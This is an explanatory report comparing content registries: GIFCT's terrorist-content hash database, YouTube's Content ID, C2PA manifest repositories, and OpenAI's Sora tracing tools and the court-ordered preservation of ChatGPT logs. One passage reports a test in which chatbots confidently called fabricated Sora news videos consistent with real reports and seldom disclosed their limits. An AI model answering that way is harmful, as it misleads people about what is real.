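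The newer criteria depend more on what the content does than on who produced it. This makes the database fairer, at least in principle, but it also requires members to make more judgements. At the end of 2025, about 92% of hashes had a label for the type of behaviour, and about three quarters of those labels were for the glorification of terrorist acts. GIFCT defines this as content that glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact. A video of a killing is fairly easy to recognise, but two moderators could reasonably disagree about whether a song or poster condones one.

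GIFCT found in 2022 that experts within a single company did not always apply the labels consistently. Its example was the manifesto of the Buffalo, New York, supermarket attacker, which both glorifies terrorism and gives instructions. Other errors arose because extremist groups had started or stopped using existing material. If a group adopts a popular image as its emblem, a hash of the image will also match posts by people who have never heard of the group.

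The available figures don't show how far the balance has shifted. Members can label hashes by ideology, but in 2022 GIFCT reported that only 0.05% of hashes had such a label. Of those, it put 96.56% under Islamist extremism, 1.60% under white supremacy and 0.04% under misogynist violence. These figures can't all be right, because 0.05% of 2.1 million hashes is about 1,050, and 0.04% of 1,050 is less than one hash. GIFCT's report for 2025 gives no breakdown by ideology.

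The problem of definition had practical effects when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and some of the attackers filmed the violence. The United States and the European Union list Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but the Security Council does not. GIFCT activated only the lowest level of its incident procedure, which did not allow members to share hashes. Each company could still remove the footage under its own rules, but the shared criteria gave companies no obvious basis for adding it to the database. GIFCT does not explain the choice of level in its public list of activations.

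### Journalists, researchers and evidence of war crimes

A still from an ISIS video produces practically the same hash in a recruitment post and in a newspaper's report on the recruiters. A match doesn't show which kind of post the image is in, so the platform must look at the rest of the post. A platform that removes matches automatically will remove the newspaper's post as well.

Counter-terrorism removals have already affected researchers. Zelin, who studies jihadist groups, writes that dozens of researchers or more lost their Telegram accounts in November 2019, when Telegram and the EU police agency Europol held a day of action against ISIS propaganda. Those bans did not come from GIFCT's database, but the database faces the same difficulty, because a researcher who collects propaganda can look much like a supporter who follows it. Zelin also argues that such removals make it harder for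 outsiders to hold the platforms to account.

Human rights investigators face a more lasting loss. Armed groups sometimes film their own crimes, and the recordings may identify the killers, victims and place. GIFCT excludes bystander footage, which reduces the risk to other evidence. But the database is meant for recordings by perpetrators, even when they would be the best evidence in a trial.

A company may remove a video, add its hash to the database and later delete its own copy, so the hash can outlast the evidence. If an investigator tries to upload a surviving copy to another platform, the hash may cause that platform to block it. GIFCT can't help a court recover the video because it has never had the file.

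Possible solutions are largely legal. In 2022, Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic, a group that preserves digital evidence of human rights abuses, led a paper for GIFCT on privacy and access to data. It used Yemen and Ukraine as case studies and examined the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when companies may disclose users' stored data. A legal exception could let companies keep removed footage longer and give it to investigators. Someone would still have to decide which investigators qualify, and a large archive of atrocity footage would need protection from thieves and from governments looking for witnesses.

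### What two reviews changed

GIFCT hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) in December 2020 to assess its effects on human rights. BSR published the assessment in July 2021 with 47 recommendations. It noted that GIFCT is often only indirectly connected to any harm, because its members decide what to remove, but still advised GIFCT to check its own work for risks to rights such as free expression, privacy and equal treatment.

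In its 2022 progress report, GIFCT listed two recommendations as completed that year and 21 as in progress. The table compares some of these recommendations with what GIFCT has done since.

| BSR's recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Adopt a human rights policy | Completed in 2022 |
| Choose entries using a common understanding of terrorist content | GIFCT widened its criteria and published a guide to definitions in 2022 |
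| Open the board to companies beyond the founders | Two elected companies joined for 2026 |
| Develop measures of how members use the database | Referred to the board in 2022; the 2025 report gives no number of matches or removals |
| Publish summaries of board and advisory committee minutes | By 2022, the two bodies and GIFCT's staff shared minutes with one another |
| Work towards legal exceptions for evidence | A working paper in 2022, with further discussions planned |

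GIFCT has made more progress on its policies and membership rules than on publishing information about the database. BSR's advice on measuring how the database is used matters most to the public, because without the number of matches, removals and successful appeals, nobody can tell whether it mostly stops execution videos or also removes a lot of news reporting. The companies may have those figures for their own platforms, but GIFCT doesn't publish a total.

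GIFCT plans further work on the recommendations in 2026. It is also taking over the human rights reviews of new members, which it used to carry out with BSR. This may be quicker, but an outside consultancy will no longer check whether applicants meet the human rights condition.

The other review dealt directly with the inclusion criteria. Researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led a working group in 2024 with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was to meet about five times to look for gaps in the criteria and suggest additions. START then wrote a report on how to make the database more transparent and accurate.

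In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) promised to implement the recommendations that year. Its annual report doesn't list which ones it has implemented and still refers readers to the inclusion criteria of December 2022. The working group had also looked at why so few members comment on entries, but the share of hashes with feedback did not noticeably change.

GIFCT is planning to share more than hashes. Its members' investigators concluded in 2025 that hashes alone were not enough, because extremists move between platforms. During the 2024 review of GIFCT's incident procedures, there was also widespread concern about AI-generated content after attacks, which a hash list can't catch while it is new. GIFCT has written a new non-disclosure agreement so that investigators can exchange other signals. These could include information about particular accounts, whereas the database contains no user data.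 GIFCT promises safeguards for human rights.

### Would separate lists be better?

GIFCT's main defence is that it shares information and leaves decisions to its members. Adding a hash does not remove content from other platforms. Members do not have to use the database, they can ignore entries they dispute, and the criteria are meant to cover only severe material on which they broadly agree.

Each member is formally free to decide for itself, which answers the charge that GIFCT is a central censor, but a member may still rely too heavily on another company's judgment. A small platform with three moderators and no Arabic speaker will probably accept YouTube's label. Even professional reviewers of child-abuse material agreed more often when they could see earlier votes. A mistaken entry can therefore lead several companies to make the same mistake.

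Separate lists would limit each error to one company. The large platforms would still remove terrorist content using their own lists, but those lists would have no shared criteria, and competitors couldn't comment on them. Small platforms would have to find every video themselves, and many couldn't afford to. An extremist whose video YouTube had removed could post it on a smaller site.

The music video case is good evidence for sharing hashes. A company noticed the mistake because it was using another company's hashes, and its comment led to a much wider clean-up. On a private list, the two hashes might still be there. But this kind of correction works only when members check their matches and report the bad ones, and about 98% of entries have no comment from a second company.

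## Registries of originals: YouTube's Content ID and Content Credentials repositories

Contributors to a registry of originals want others to recognise their work, whereas GIFCT's members share entries for material they want to keep off their platforms. YouTube's Content ID is one of the largest registries of originals, and YouTube alone decides who may add entries and what can happen after a match. The repositories for Content Credentials, the signed metadata that records how someone made a file, have a more open design. Several companies each hold their own records, and other companies' software can search them through a common interface.

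### How Content ID works

Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so software does nearly all of the checking:

1. A rightsholder with access, such as a film studio or record label, gives YouTube a copy of a work, called a reference file. It also states which rights it owns and in which countries.
2. YouTube computes fingerprints of the reference file's sound and pictures and stores them.
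3. YouTube's software compares each new upload with the stored fingerprints.
4. A match produces a claim on the video, and YouTube applies the policy that the rightsholder chose in advance. The rightsholder can block the video, earn money from advertising on it, or leave it alone and track how many people watch it.

Rightsholders chose to earn money from more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID. A label may therefore prefer that a popular fan video stay online. A claim usually affects only the video, not the uploader's account, as YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains. However, any active claim on a Short of one to three minutes blocks the video, whichever policy the rightsholder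 chose.

Some rightsholders can also search for videos and claim them manually. They made about 6.9 million such claims in 2024, and uploaders disputed 1.13% of them, more than twice the rate for automated claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Manual claims may involve harder cases that the software missed, but the higher dispute rate is not evidence that people make fewer mistakes than the software.

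### Disputes over claims

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can challenge it in three stages:

1. The uploader disputes the claim. The dispute goes to the claimant, not to YouTube, and the claimant has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it.
2. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant must then either release the claim or send YouTube a formal request to remove the video. A removal puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and three strikes can cost the uploader the channel.
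3. The uploader can answer the removal with a counter-notification. YouTube then puts the video back unless the claimant goes to court.

The 2025 figures show how few claims get that far.

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2.5 billion |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12.8 million (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 8.7 million (67%) |
| Claims that reached the final stage | 10,698 |
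| Lawsuits | Fewer than 107 |

Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. YouTube's 2021 transparency report cited the low dispute rate as evidence that errors are rare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called this reasoning laughable, because many creators do not dispute claims for fear of losing their channels. That fear is reasonable, because an appeal can lead to a strike.

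Nobody outside YouTube can settle the argument with the published numbers. A successful dispute doesn't always mean the claim was wrong. Google counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond in time, and a claimant may let a valid claim go because the video earns almost nothing. The number of successful disputes also leaves out uploaders who never disputed a wrong claim. If uploaders dispute only one wrong claim in ten, the 8.7 million successful disputes would correspond to about 87 million wrong claims, or 3.5% of all claims.

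### Who can add entries

YouTube offers rightsholders three main tools, and the most powerful has the fewest users. The conditions below come from YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2022, and the numbers are for 2025.

| Tool | Who can use it | Rightsholders who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Webform for removal requests | Everyone | 295,531 |
| Copyright Match Tool, which finds reuploads | Members of YouTube's Partner Program, or people with a short history of removal requests | 173,338 |
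| Content ID | Rightsholders who show that they need it, understand copyright and can manage it | 4,454 |

YouTube counted 7,626 partners with access to Content ID in 2025, down from more than 9,000 in late 2022. Of the 7,626, 4,454 used it and 3,172 did not. The active users accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube, averaging about 560,000 claims each. YouTube regularly reviews partners' access and sometimes moves a partner to a simpler tool.

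YouTube argues for keeping Content ID closed because mistakes in reference files spread. In its first transparency report, it explained that a file with flawed or conflicting ownership data can harm other rightsholders and block lawful speech. Content ID puts uncertain claims in a queue that the partner needs staff to handle. YouTube also says that abuse is far more common in its open webform. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false assertions of ownership, a rate more than ten times higher than in the other tools.

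These figures justify some vetting, but a low rate of abuse in a very large system can still affect many people. Uploaders won 8.7 million Content ID disputes in 2025, about three times the number of videos that YouTube removed after webform requests. Access depends on an applicant's scale and staffing as well as honesty, so a composer who owns all of her work and has never made a false claim can fail to qualify because she has too few works and no team.

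### Schneider v. YouTube

Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning composer, sued YouTube in 2020 over access to Content ID. She argued that YouTube gave "powerful copyright owners" such as record labels a tool to block or earn from unauthorised copies but denied it to "ordinary owners", who had to search for copies themselves. According to Complete Music Update, she also argued that the manual system was defective, so YouTube was failing to meet its obligations under copyright law.

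Schneider wanted to sue on behalf of a large group of copyright owners, which other reports put at 10,000 to 20,000. Judge James Donato refused to allow this in May 2023, according to Radio X's *YouTube Won't Face Copyright Class Action Over Anti-Piracy Tools, Judge Rules* (2023). According to Cord Cutters News' *YouTube Anti-Piracy Lawsuit Dismissed In a Huge Win For Google*, he thought the owners' cases were too different to decide together. The damages a single composer could win would hardly cover the cost of a trial against Google. Schneider and YouTube agreed to end the case shortly before the trial was due to start on 12 June, on terms that prevent her from suing over the same matter again.

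The court therefore never decided whether a platform that runs a registry of originals must open it to small owners. Its refusal to certify the group also makes it harder for other owners to raise the question, because each would have to prove ownership and infringement separately.

### False claims of ownership

The Schneider case also gave YouTube an example of the abuse it feared. Pirate Monitor, one of the original plaintiffs, had to drop out after evidence emerged that it had used improper methods to try to gain access to Content ID. YouTube alleged that the company had uploaded videos from disguised accounts and then reported them as infringing, which would have made it look like a rightsholder with a record of valid requests.

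Vetting did not stop a much larger fraud. In 2023 a US court sentenced an Arizona man to almost six years in prison for a scheme in which he and a partner collected about $23 million in YouTube royalties by claiming more than 50,000 songs they didn't own. They didn't need their own Content ID access because they worked through a company that had it. YouTube had vetted the company, but the false information came from its clients.

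In each of these claims, the fingerprint match would have been correct, because the uploaded video did contain the song. The error was in the statement of who owned it. Better matching software would only have found more videos for the fraudsters to claim. Honest partners can make similar errors. If a television channel broadcasts a space agency's video, which anyone may use, and then registers the whole programme, Content ID could claim every copy of the video, including the agency's own upload.

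YouTube often has no official record to check ownership against, because in most countries authors get copyright without registering their work. Several people may also own different rights in one song. A registry of originals can therefore show that two recordings are the same far more reliably than it can show who owns them.

### Audible Magic and AI music

Audible Magic, a Californian company, runs a private fingerprint database that many platforms share. It identifies recordings for social networks, record labels, music publishers and film studios. In April 2025 it agreed to do the same for Udio, a service that generates songs from written requests. Udio's tracks are now fingerprinted as they are generated, and Audible Magic adds the fingerprints to a database built directly from Udio's output (Audible Magic, 2025).

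The two companies call this a "content control pipeline", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*. Streaming services, and the distributors that deliver songs to them, can use it to recognise Udio's tracks. They have good reason to, given how many AI tracks are arriving. Music AI cited reports in 2025 that the streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 20,000 a day, and by October 2026 the figure was nearly 90,000.

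Suno, Udio's best-known rival, also works with Audible Magic, but for a different purpose. Suno lets users build new songs from recordings they upload, and Suno (2024) announced that it would check those uploads with Audible Magic's software. Audible Magic explained that the aim is to block copyrighted recordings. Neither announcement mentions registering the songs that Suno generates, so a track that matches nothing in the database may still have come from Suno.

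Audible Magic now holds both a registry of originals and part of an output log, so a distributor can check a new track against commercial recordings and Udio songs at once. This is also the closest existing example of an AI company giving its output log to an outside holder, which has less reason than Udio to hide an embarrassing match. Krishna and colleagues did not test this arrangement for text.

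However, Audible Magic has its own commercial interests. Its customers include record labels, and the major labels were suing Udio and Suno when the partnership began. Audible Magic would be an obvious source of evidence for a court trying to establish how many songs Udio had produced or how closely they resembled the labels' recordings. It can also set the terms on which distributors search the database.

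A registry of fingerprints taken when AI songs are generated can, like a log of chatbot answers, produce misleading matches when a user supplies the material. If a guitarist uploads her own recording to an AI music service and asks it to add drums, a distributor that later checks the original recording against the registry might treat it as AI music. The registry also covers songs that users never publish, although a fingerprint reveals little about the user unless someone can link it to an account.

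### Recovering Content Credentials after a platform removes them

Content ID and Audible Magic identify works but generally don't show how they were made. Content Credentials do, but platforms often remove them when users upload files. C2PA, the industry body behind the standard, has specified a way to recover them by looking up a stored copy.

The lookup relies on a soft binding, which is a watermark or fingerprint that connects a piece of content with its manifest, the signed package of statements about it. Every manifest must also contain a hard binding, an exact cryptographic hash of the file. If a photographer at the flooded station used software that supports both, the process would work like this:

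1. The software places a watermark containing an identifying number in the photograph, or computes a fingerprint of it, and records this soft binding in the manifest.
2. The photographer agrees to store a copy of the manifest in a manifest repository, an online database of manifests.
3. A social media platform compresses the photograph and strips the manifest.
4. The news editor's software reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint and sends a query to the repository.
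5. The repository answers with the identifiers of all matching manifests. It may add a score from 0 to 100 for the strength of each match.
6. The software downloads the manifest and checks its signature, and the editor compares the small picture stored in it with the photograph.

The editor has to compare the pictures because the compressed photograph no longer matches the exact hash in the manifest. The signature proves that nobody has altered the manifest, but only the soft binding connects the manifest to this copy of the picture. C2PA's implementation guidance therefore recommends that a person check matches from a fingerprint search. Because a forger could copy a watermark from a real photograph into a fake one, the guidance also suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest, so that software can check whether the questioned picture has a similar one. A small but important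 edit might leave the fingerprint almost unchanged, so the editor should still compare the pictures.

A lookup can also expose a false manifest. C2PA gives the example of a forger who takes a journalist's video of unrest, replaces her manifest with his own, and presents the video as footage of a more recent event. A news producer who searches a repository with the video's fingerprint finds the journalist's manifest, whose timestamp is several years earlier. This works only if she stored her manifest in the repository. In another of C2PA's examples, the forger destroys the original watermark, adds his own, and registers his false manifest. The lookup then returns his manifest, and the viewer has to notice who signed it.

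Anyone can also create a manifest for an old picture, since the standard allows repositories to hold records for media that predate it. The repositories share Content ID's basic problem, because a stored record shows that someone made a claim but doesn't prove the claim true. A false record in a repository does less direct harm, however, since it doesn't redirect money or block anything by itself. The table compares the two designs.

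| | Content ID | Content Credentials repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | YouTube | Several companies, each with its own records |
| Who can add entries | 7,626 approved rightsholders | People whose software supports a repository |
| Who can search | YouTube, for its own uploads | Anyone the holder admits |
| What an entry states | Who owns a work | How somebody made a file |
| What happens after a match | YouTube applies the owner's policy | A person sees the record |

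Signatures also limit what a repository's holder can do. Adobe could delete or withhold a camera maker's manifest, but it could not alter the manifest without invalidating the signature. YouTube's partners, by contrast, have to trust YouTube to keep their entries correctly.

### Who runs the repositories

No single repository covers all content. Adobe runs one called the Content Credentials Cloud, and users of its free Content Authenticity app can attach recoverable credentials to their work. Digimarc, a watermarking company, offers a similar service for businesses. C2PA describes repositories belonging to a consortium of news organisations, but only as an example of how the system could work.

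The editor's software has to find out which company to ask for the manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a solution that Adobe and Digimarc have demonstrated. A picture carries two watermarks. The first contains the identifying number, and the second, which any software can read, contains the name of the technology used for the first. A browser extension reads the second watermark, loads the right company's reader, and retrieves the manifest from that company.

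Software can also consult C2PA's official list of soft binding methods. Developers apply to have their methods listed, and C2PA's Technical Working Group decides whether to accept them and can remove malicious or faulty ones. The first 44 entries are 36 watermarks and eight fingerprints, from companies including Microsoft, Adobe and Digimarc. Only six of them give the web address of a lookup service, and all six come from three companies: Trufo, AIWatermark and DeepMark. DeepMark describes its service as a demonstration that signs manifests with test certificates, which no trust authority accepts. For the other entries, third-party software can identify the method but must find out elsewhere where to send the query.

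Another entry is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard for computing codes from text, images, audio and video. Two registries that both used it could compare their entries without sharing files, though someone would still have to keep the records. A company on the list, WritersLogic, describes one of its text fingerprints as compatible with ISCC. The ISCC entry gives no lookup address either.

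For cases where software can't find or search every repository, C2PA has specified a shared index on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers keep copies of. The index stores the soft binding and the repository's address, not the manifest. The index needs no central holder, but entries on such ledgers are usually hard to erase. If a photographer had her manifest deleted, the index could still show that it had existed and which repository had held it.

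### Who decides which signers to trust

Storage is spread among companies, but C2PA decides centrally whose signatures count. Anyone with the right software can sign a manifest, so C2PA has a trust list of certification authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates, to help checkers recognise reliable signers. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, an approved product must use a certificate that traces back to an authority on the list, and checking software must consult the list.

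C2PA introduced the official list in a January 2024 version of its standard, but for some time the list in use was an unofficial interim one that it maintained internally, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges. The Conformance Program, which began in June 2025, replaced this with published rules. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026 and promised that content signed with a valid certificate from that list would remain valid under the old model. After the freeze, C2PA's public Verify website was still using the interim list.

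Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a talk about the programme by Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design it. C2PA's Steering Committee, made up of member companies, has final authority, and a task force runs the programme. A company that makes a camera or editing software fills in a form, has its application reviewed and signs a legal agreement before its product appears on a public list of those approved. At the start, companies only had to declare that their products met the requirements, because C2PA had no way to audit them. It plans to add independent checks, and probably fees.

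Approval applies to products, not people. A certificate is evidence, for example, that an approved camera signed the photograph, but not that the photographer is honest or that the scene in front of the camera was real. The standard also lets a signer separate statements its product generated, such as the type of edit, from information users supplied, such as a name.

The arrangement gives a small group of companies considerable influence. A human rights group that writes its own camera app can sign manifests, but checking software may show its signature as unknown until the app gets through the programme. These effects matter more as laws come to depend on the standard. IPTC notes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the requirements for signed metadata in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, which uses C2PA metadata for its images, is one of several AI companies that help govern the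 standard and need to comply with it.

Still, anyone can read C2PA's rules and list of approved products, while applicants rejected by Content ID get less information. Nobody can force all checkers to use C2PA's list. A group of newsrooms could publish its own list of signers and write software that accepts either list, although ordinary viewers would probably see only the default.

### What a lookup reveals to the repository

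A person who looks up a picture reveals their interest in it to the repository's operator. How much else the operator learns depends on which of three search methods the software uses.

| What the software sends | What the repository receives |
|---|---|
| The file | The complete picture, including one that nobody has published |
| A watermark number or fingerprint | A short code, which points to a known picture if there is a match |
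| A web address | The place where the person found the picture, and the picture, which the repository downloads |

However a user queries a repository, its operator can usually see the time of the query and the internet address it came from. Sending only a code is the most private option, and C2PA notes that software can compute the code on the user's own device. But this isn't always practical, and a fingerprint can reveal a rough likeness of the picture.

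Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a less private method. A developer reads the watermark on their own computer, then sends Adobe the watermark number, the whole image file and an access key. The file probably lets Adobe compute a fingerprint and search with both the fingerprint and the watermark, which should reduce errors. But a newspaper checking a leaked photograph would send it to Adobe before publication, and the access key could identify the newspaper.

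Automatic lookups would reveal more about readers. In one of C2PA's examples, a reader has set a browser to query well-known repositories whenever it detects a watermark. A repository could then build a partial record of which pictures that reader sees and when. C2PA recommends, but does not require, asking users for consent before any query. A repository could avoid seeing individual searches by offering a downloadable index or a private lookup like the one Google has developed.

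### Anonymity for journalists and activists

The photographer may face greater risks than the person checking the picture. A manifest can contain the exact location and time of a photograph and details about who took it. This is useful evidence for a press agency, but it may be enough to identify someone who has filmed police violence in a country where that is dangerous.

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has pressed for stronger privacy protection in the EU's Code of Practice. It wants signed metadata to contain no personal information by default, and people to be able to have such information removed later. It argues that system provenance, which describes the tools and edits used, should stay attached to the file, while personal provenance, which could lead back to an individual, should stay protected unless that individual chooses otherwise.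 An editor could then learn that a picture was taken with a phone camera and altered with an AI tool, without learning whose phone it was.

In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon (2025), of the World Privacy Forum, found that the standard's users disagree about whether creators should be identified. Some want creators' names permanently attached to their work to protect their rights, while others do not want to be identifiable at all. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that the system could reduce people's control over their personal information and help others suppress speech. Kaye and Dixon add that missing credentials can make people trust a picture less. An activist who removes the metadata from footage for safety may therefore find that fewer people believe it.

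The standard allows for privacy in several ways. Using it is voluntary, and the signature identifies a product, so a manifest need not contain a name. Software can encrypt parts of a manifest, or redact them and record the redaction. A publisher can also replace the original manifest with one that contains only the publisher's information. A newspaper could then vouch for a photograph without revealing who took it, much as it protects other sources.

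Soft bindings can undo these protections. Suppose an activist's camera app stores a photograph's full manifest, including the location, in a repository. The activist redacts the location, adds a new manifest and publishes the photograph. A police officer then computes the photograph's fingerprint and searches the repository for it. Because the redaction didn't change the picture, the search can return the earlier manifest with the location still in it.

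C2PA acknowledges this risk. It recommends that software add soft bindings only if the user opts in, and that companies explain the trade-off. It also recommends that repositories let creators delete or redact their records, or decide which manifests the public can search. A creator could keep a detailed version private and show everyone else a shorter one. These are only recommendations, though, and Kaye and Dixon warn that products may override the standard's privacy measures. A court could still order the company to produce a hidden manifest.

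The safest choice for someone in danger is to store no detailed manifest. But if the photograph then loses its metadata, the forger in C2PA's example could be the first to register it, and a later lookup would find only the forger's version. A trusted newsroom could prevent this by registering the photograph under its own name on the day it receives it. Someone who can't safely contact a newsroom must either risk exposure by storing a record or leave the photograph without that protection.

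## OpenAI's stored outputs: the Sora search tools and the copyright court orders

A photographer can decide whether to store a manifest in a repository, but people who use an AI company's products usually add to its output log just by using them, and the company controls the record. OpenAI has used such records to trace videos made with Sora, its video generator. US judges have also ordered it to hand over tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations to publishers that were suing it.

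### Tracing videos back to Sora

OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024. The *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety document for the release, lists three ways of showing where a video came from: C2PA metadata, a visible moving watermark, and an internal "reverse video search tool". Members of OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigation team would use the tool to judge "with high confidence" whether Sora had made a video.

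Sora 2 followed in September 2025, with sound and a social app for sharing videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists "internal detection tools" for video and audio. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described "internal reverse-image and audio search tools" that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". It said these tools built on successful systems for the first Sora and for ChatGPT's images.

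OpenAI did not explain in any of these documents what the tools searched. The company certainly kept full copies of many videos, because users could return to their own, and people who had lent their likeness to Sora could see every video that contained it, including other users' unpublished drafts. But the tools may have searched fingerprints or embeddings computed from those videos. In 2024 OpenAI was planning research on "reverse embedding search", which could probably find a video even after heavy editing.

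The phrase "reverse-image search" suggests that software took still frames from a questioned clip and looked for similar frames in the log. A separate audio search would help if somebody had cropped or mirrored the picture, which defeats some image fingerprints but leaves the soundtrack intact. The image search would still be useful if somebody had replaced the sound.

Material that users supply could mislead this search, just as it could mislead a search of chatbot answers. Sora could turn a photograph into a video whose first frame looked almost exactly like the photograph, so a search for the photograph could return a match in Sora's log. An investigator would have to notice that only the first frame matched.

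Only OpenAI's staff could run a search, and the company described no procedure for a journalist, a court or another platform to request one. In 2024 it hoped to let non-profit and research organisations test its reverse-image tool. Neither of the later documents mentions such a test.

OpenAI also didn't publish an error rate for the search tools, although it reported other safety measures in detail. For example, the 2024 system card reports that software for recognising children in pictures missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children. The 2025 card shows how often Sora 2's filters blocked unsafe videos in six categories. For the search tools, OpenAI claimed only "high accuracy", which could mean that they found most Sora videos, that they rarely flagged other videos by mistake, or both. Outsiders also don't know whether the claim covered edited clips.

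### Chatbots as a substitute

In January 2026, *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) showed how little help was available to people who couldn't search the log. It describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos that presented false claims as news, then removed the visible watermarks with a free online tool. For each video, it asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

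| Chatbot | Failed without the watermark | Failed with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 78% | 0% |

The failures include answers where the chatbot declined to judge, since these didn't tell the user that the video was AI-generated. Many answers were worse. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated an invented scene of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old as consistent with news reports. Grok mistook one clip for a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist, even though the clip still had its watermark.

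The test was small, and each pair of questions concerned the same video, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The chatbots it measured were also not designed to detect Sora videos. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers included this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests.

OpenAI's system had generated all 20 videos shortly before. If the log was complete and the internal search worked as the company described, its investigators could probably have traced them, because removing a small logo changes little of a frame. But a member of the public who asked OpenAI's chatbot about the same video would nearly always have got a wrong answer or none.

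Google had begun to close this gap for its own images. In five tests, Gemini correctly recognised pictures from Google's image generator after NewsGuard removed the visible marks. Google had connected the Gemini app to a detector for its hidden SynthID watermark. The public can use such a detector to check images without anyone being given access to a log.

### What happened to the log when Sora closed

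OpenAI published its claim of "high accuracy" on 23 March 2026. A day later it announced that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the announcement and noted that the service was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app and website closed on 26 April. The programming interface (API), which let other companies build Sora into their own products, was due to close on 24 September.

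In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI told users to export their videos and warned that it would permanently delete their data after the closure and any final export period. It had already removed American users' pictures and videos made with the first version of Sora, which they had until 13 March to save, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*.

OpenAI has not announced what became of the search tools. If it deleted the videos and everything computed from them, nobody can now use the log to trace a Sora video. If it kept fingerprints, its investigators may still be able to find matches, but they would have no stored videos to check them against. Either way, the videos that people downloaded and posted elsewhere still circulate, and some will be presented as evidence of real events for years.

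Deleting the data protected Sora's users, who had no reason to expect OpenAI to keep their drafts forever. The deletion also shows how easily a tracing log can disappear for reasons unrelated to tracing. A child-protection charity exists to maintain its list, but OpenAI's Sora log was a by-product of a service the company no longer wanted to run.

### The public verification tool

On 19 May 2026, less than a month after Sora closed, OpenAI previewed a tool that lets anyone upload an image and check whether it came from ChatGPT, the company's API or its coding agent, Codex. The tool looks for Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. On 31 July the company extended it to audio and released an API that lets developers run checks from their own software. In October it announced similar work for text in the EU.

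| | Sora's internal search | Public verification tool |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Stored output from Sora | Marks in the uploaded file |
| Media | Video and audio | Images and, since July 2026, audio |
| Who can use it | OpenAI's staff | Anyone |
| If somebody has removed every mark | It can still find a match | It finds nothing |
| If the company deletes its records | It stops working | It still works |

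OpenAI is right to draw no conclusion when the public tool finds neither signal. But a person passing off an AI picture as a photograph has good reason to remove both, so the hardest cases remain unsolved. A search of stored output could still help in those cases, but the company's announcement doesn't mention one, even as a service for courts or newsrooms.

The tool also does not cover video. Someone who finds a suspected Sora clip today can use other software to look for C2PA metadata, though it may not have survived.

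The watermark, SynthID, comes from Google, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI had previously used visible marks in Sora and its own audio watermark in Voice Engine, its system for imitating voices. Google's detector can also read the SynthID marks on OpenAI's output, so a picture editor can check for output from both companies in one place. Sharing a watermark doesn't require the companies to show each other what their users have made, so it is far easier than sharing output logs would be.

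The partnership also lets the public check the results of OpenAI's tool against Google's detector, although both depend on the same technology. The public has no such check on a log that only OpenAI can search.

The main drawback is OpenAI's dependence on Google. A method that reliably removes SynthID from Google's images may well work on OpenAI's too. If the arrangement ended, OpenAI would need a replacement watermark for new images and a way to read SynthID in old ones. OpenAI has not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell who holds the keys to its watermark or whether Google learns anything when someone uses OpenAI's tool. The tool can at least distinguish OpenAI's mark from those of other companies that use SynthID.

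### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis and others have since joined the lawsuit, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Part of the dispute concerns how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles to its users, and the best evidence of this is in the conversations OpenAI has stored. OpenAI called the repetition a rare bug.

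Under US law, a company being sued must stop routinely deleting documents that may be relevant. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered the company to preserve all output that it would otherwise delete from then on.

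The order applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers, so OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise (as the judge clarified on 27 May), ChatGPT Edu, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts and answers.

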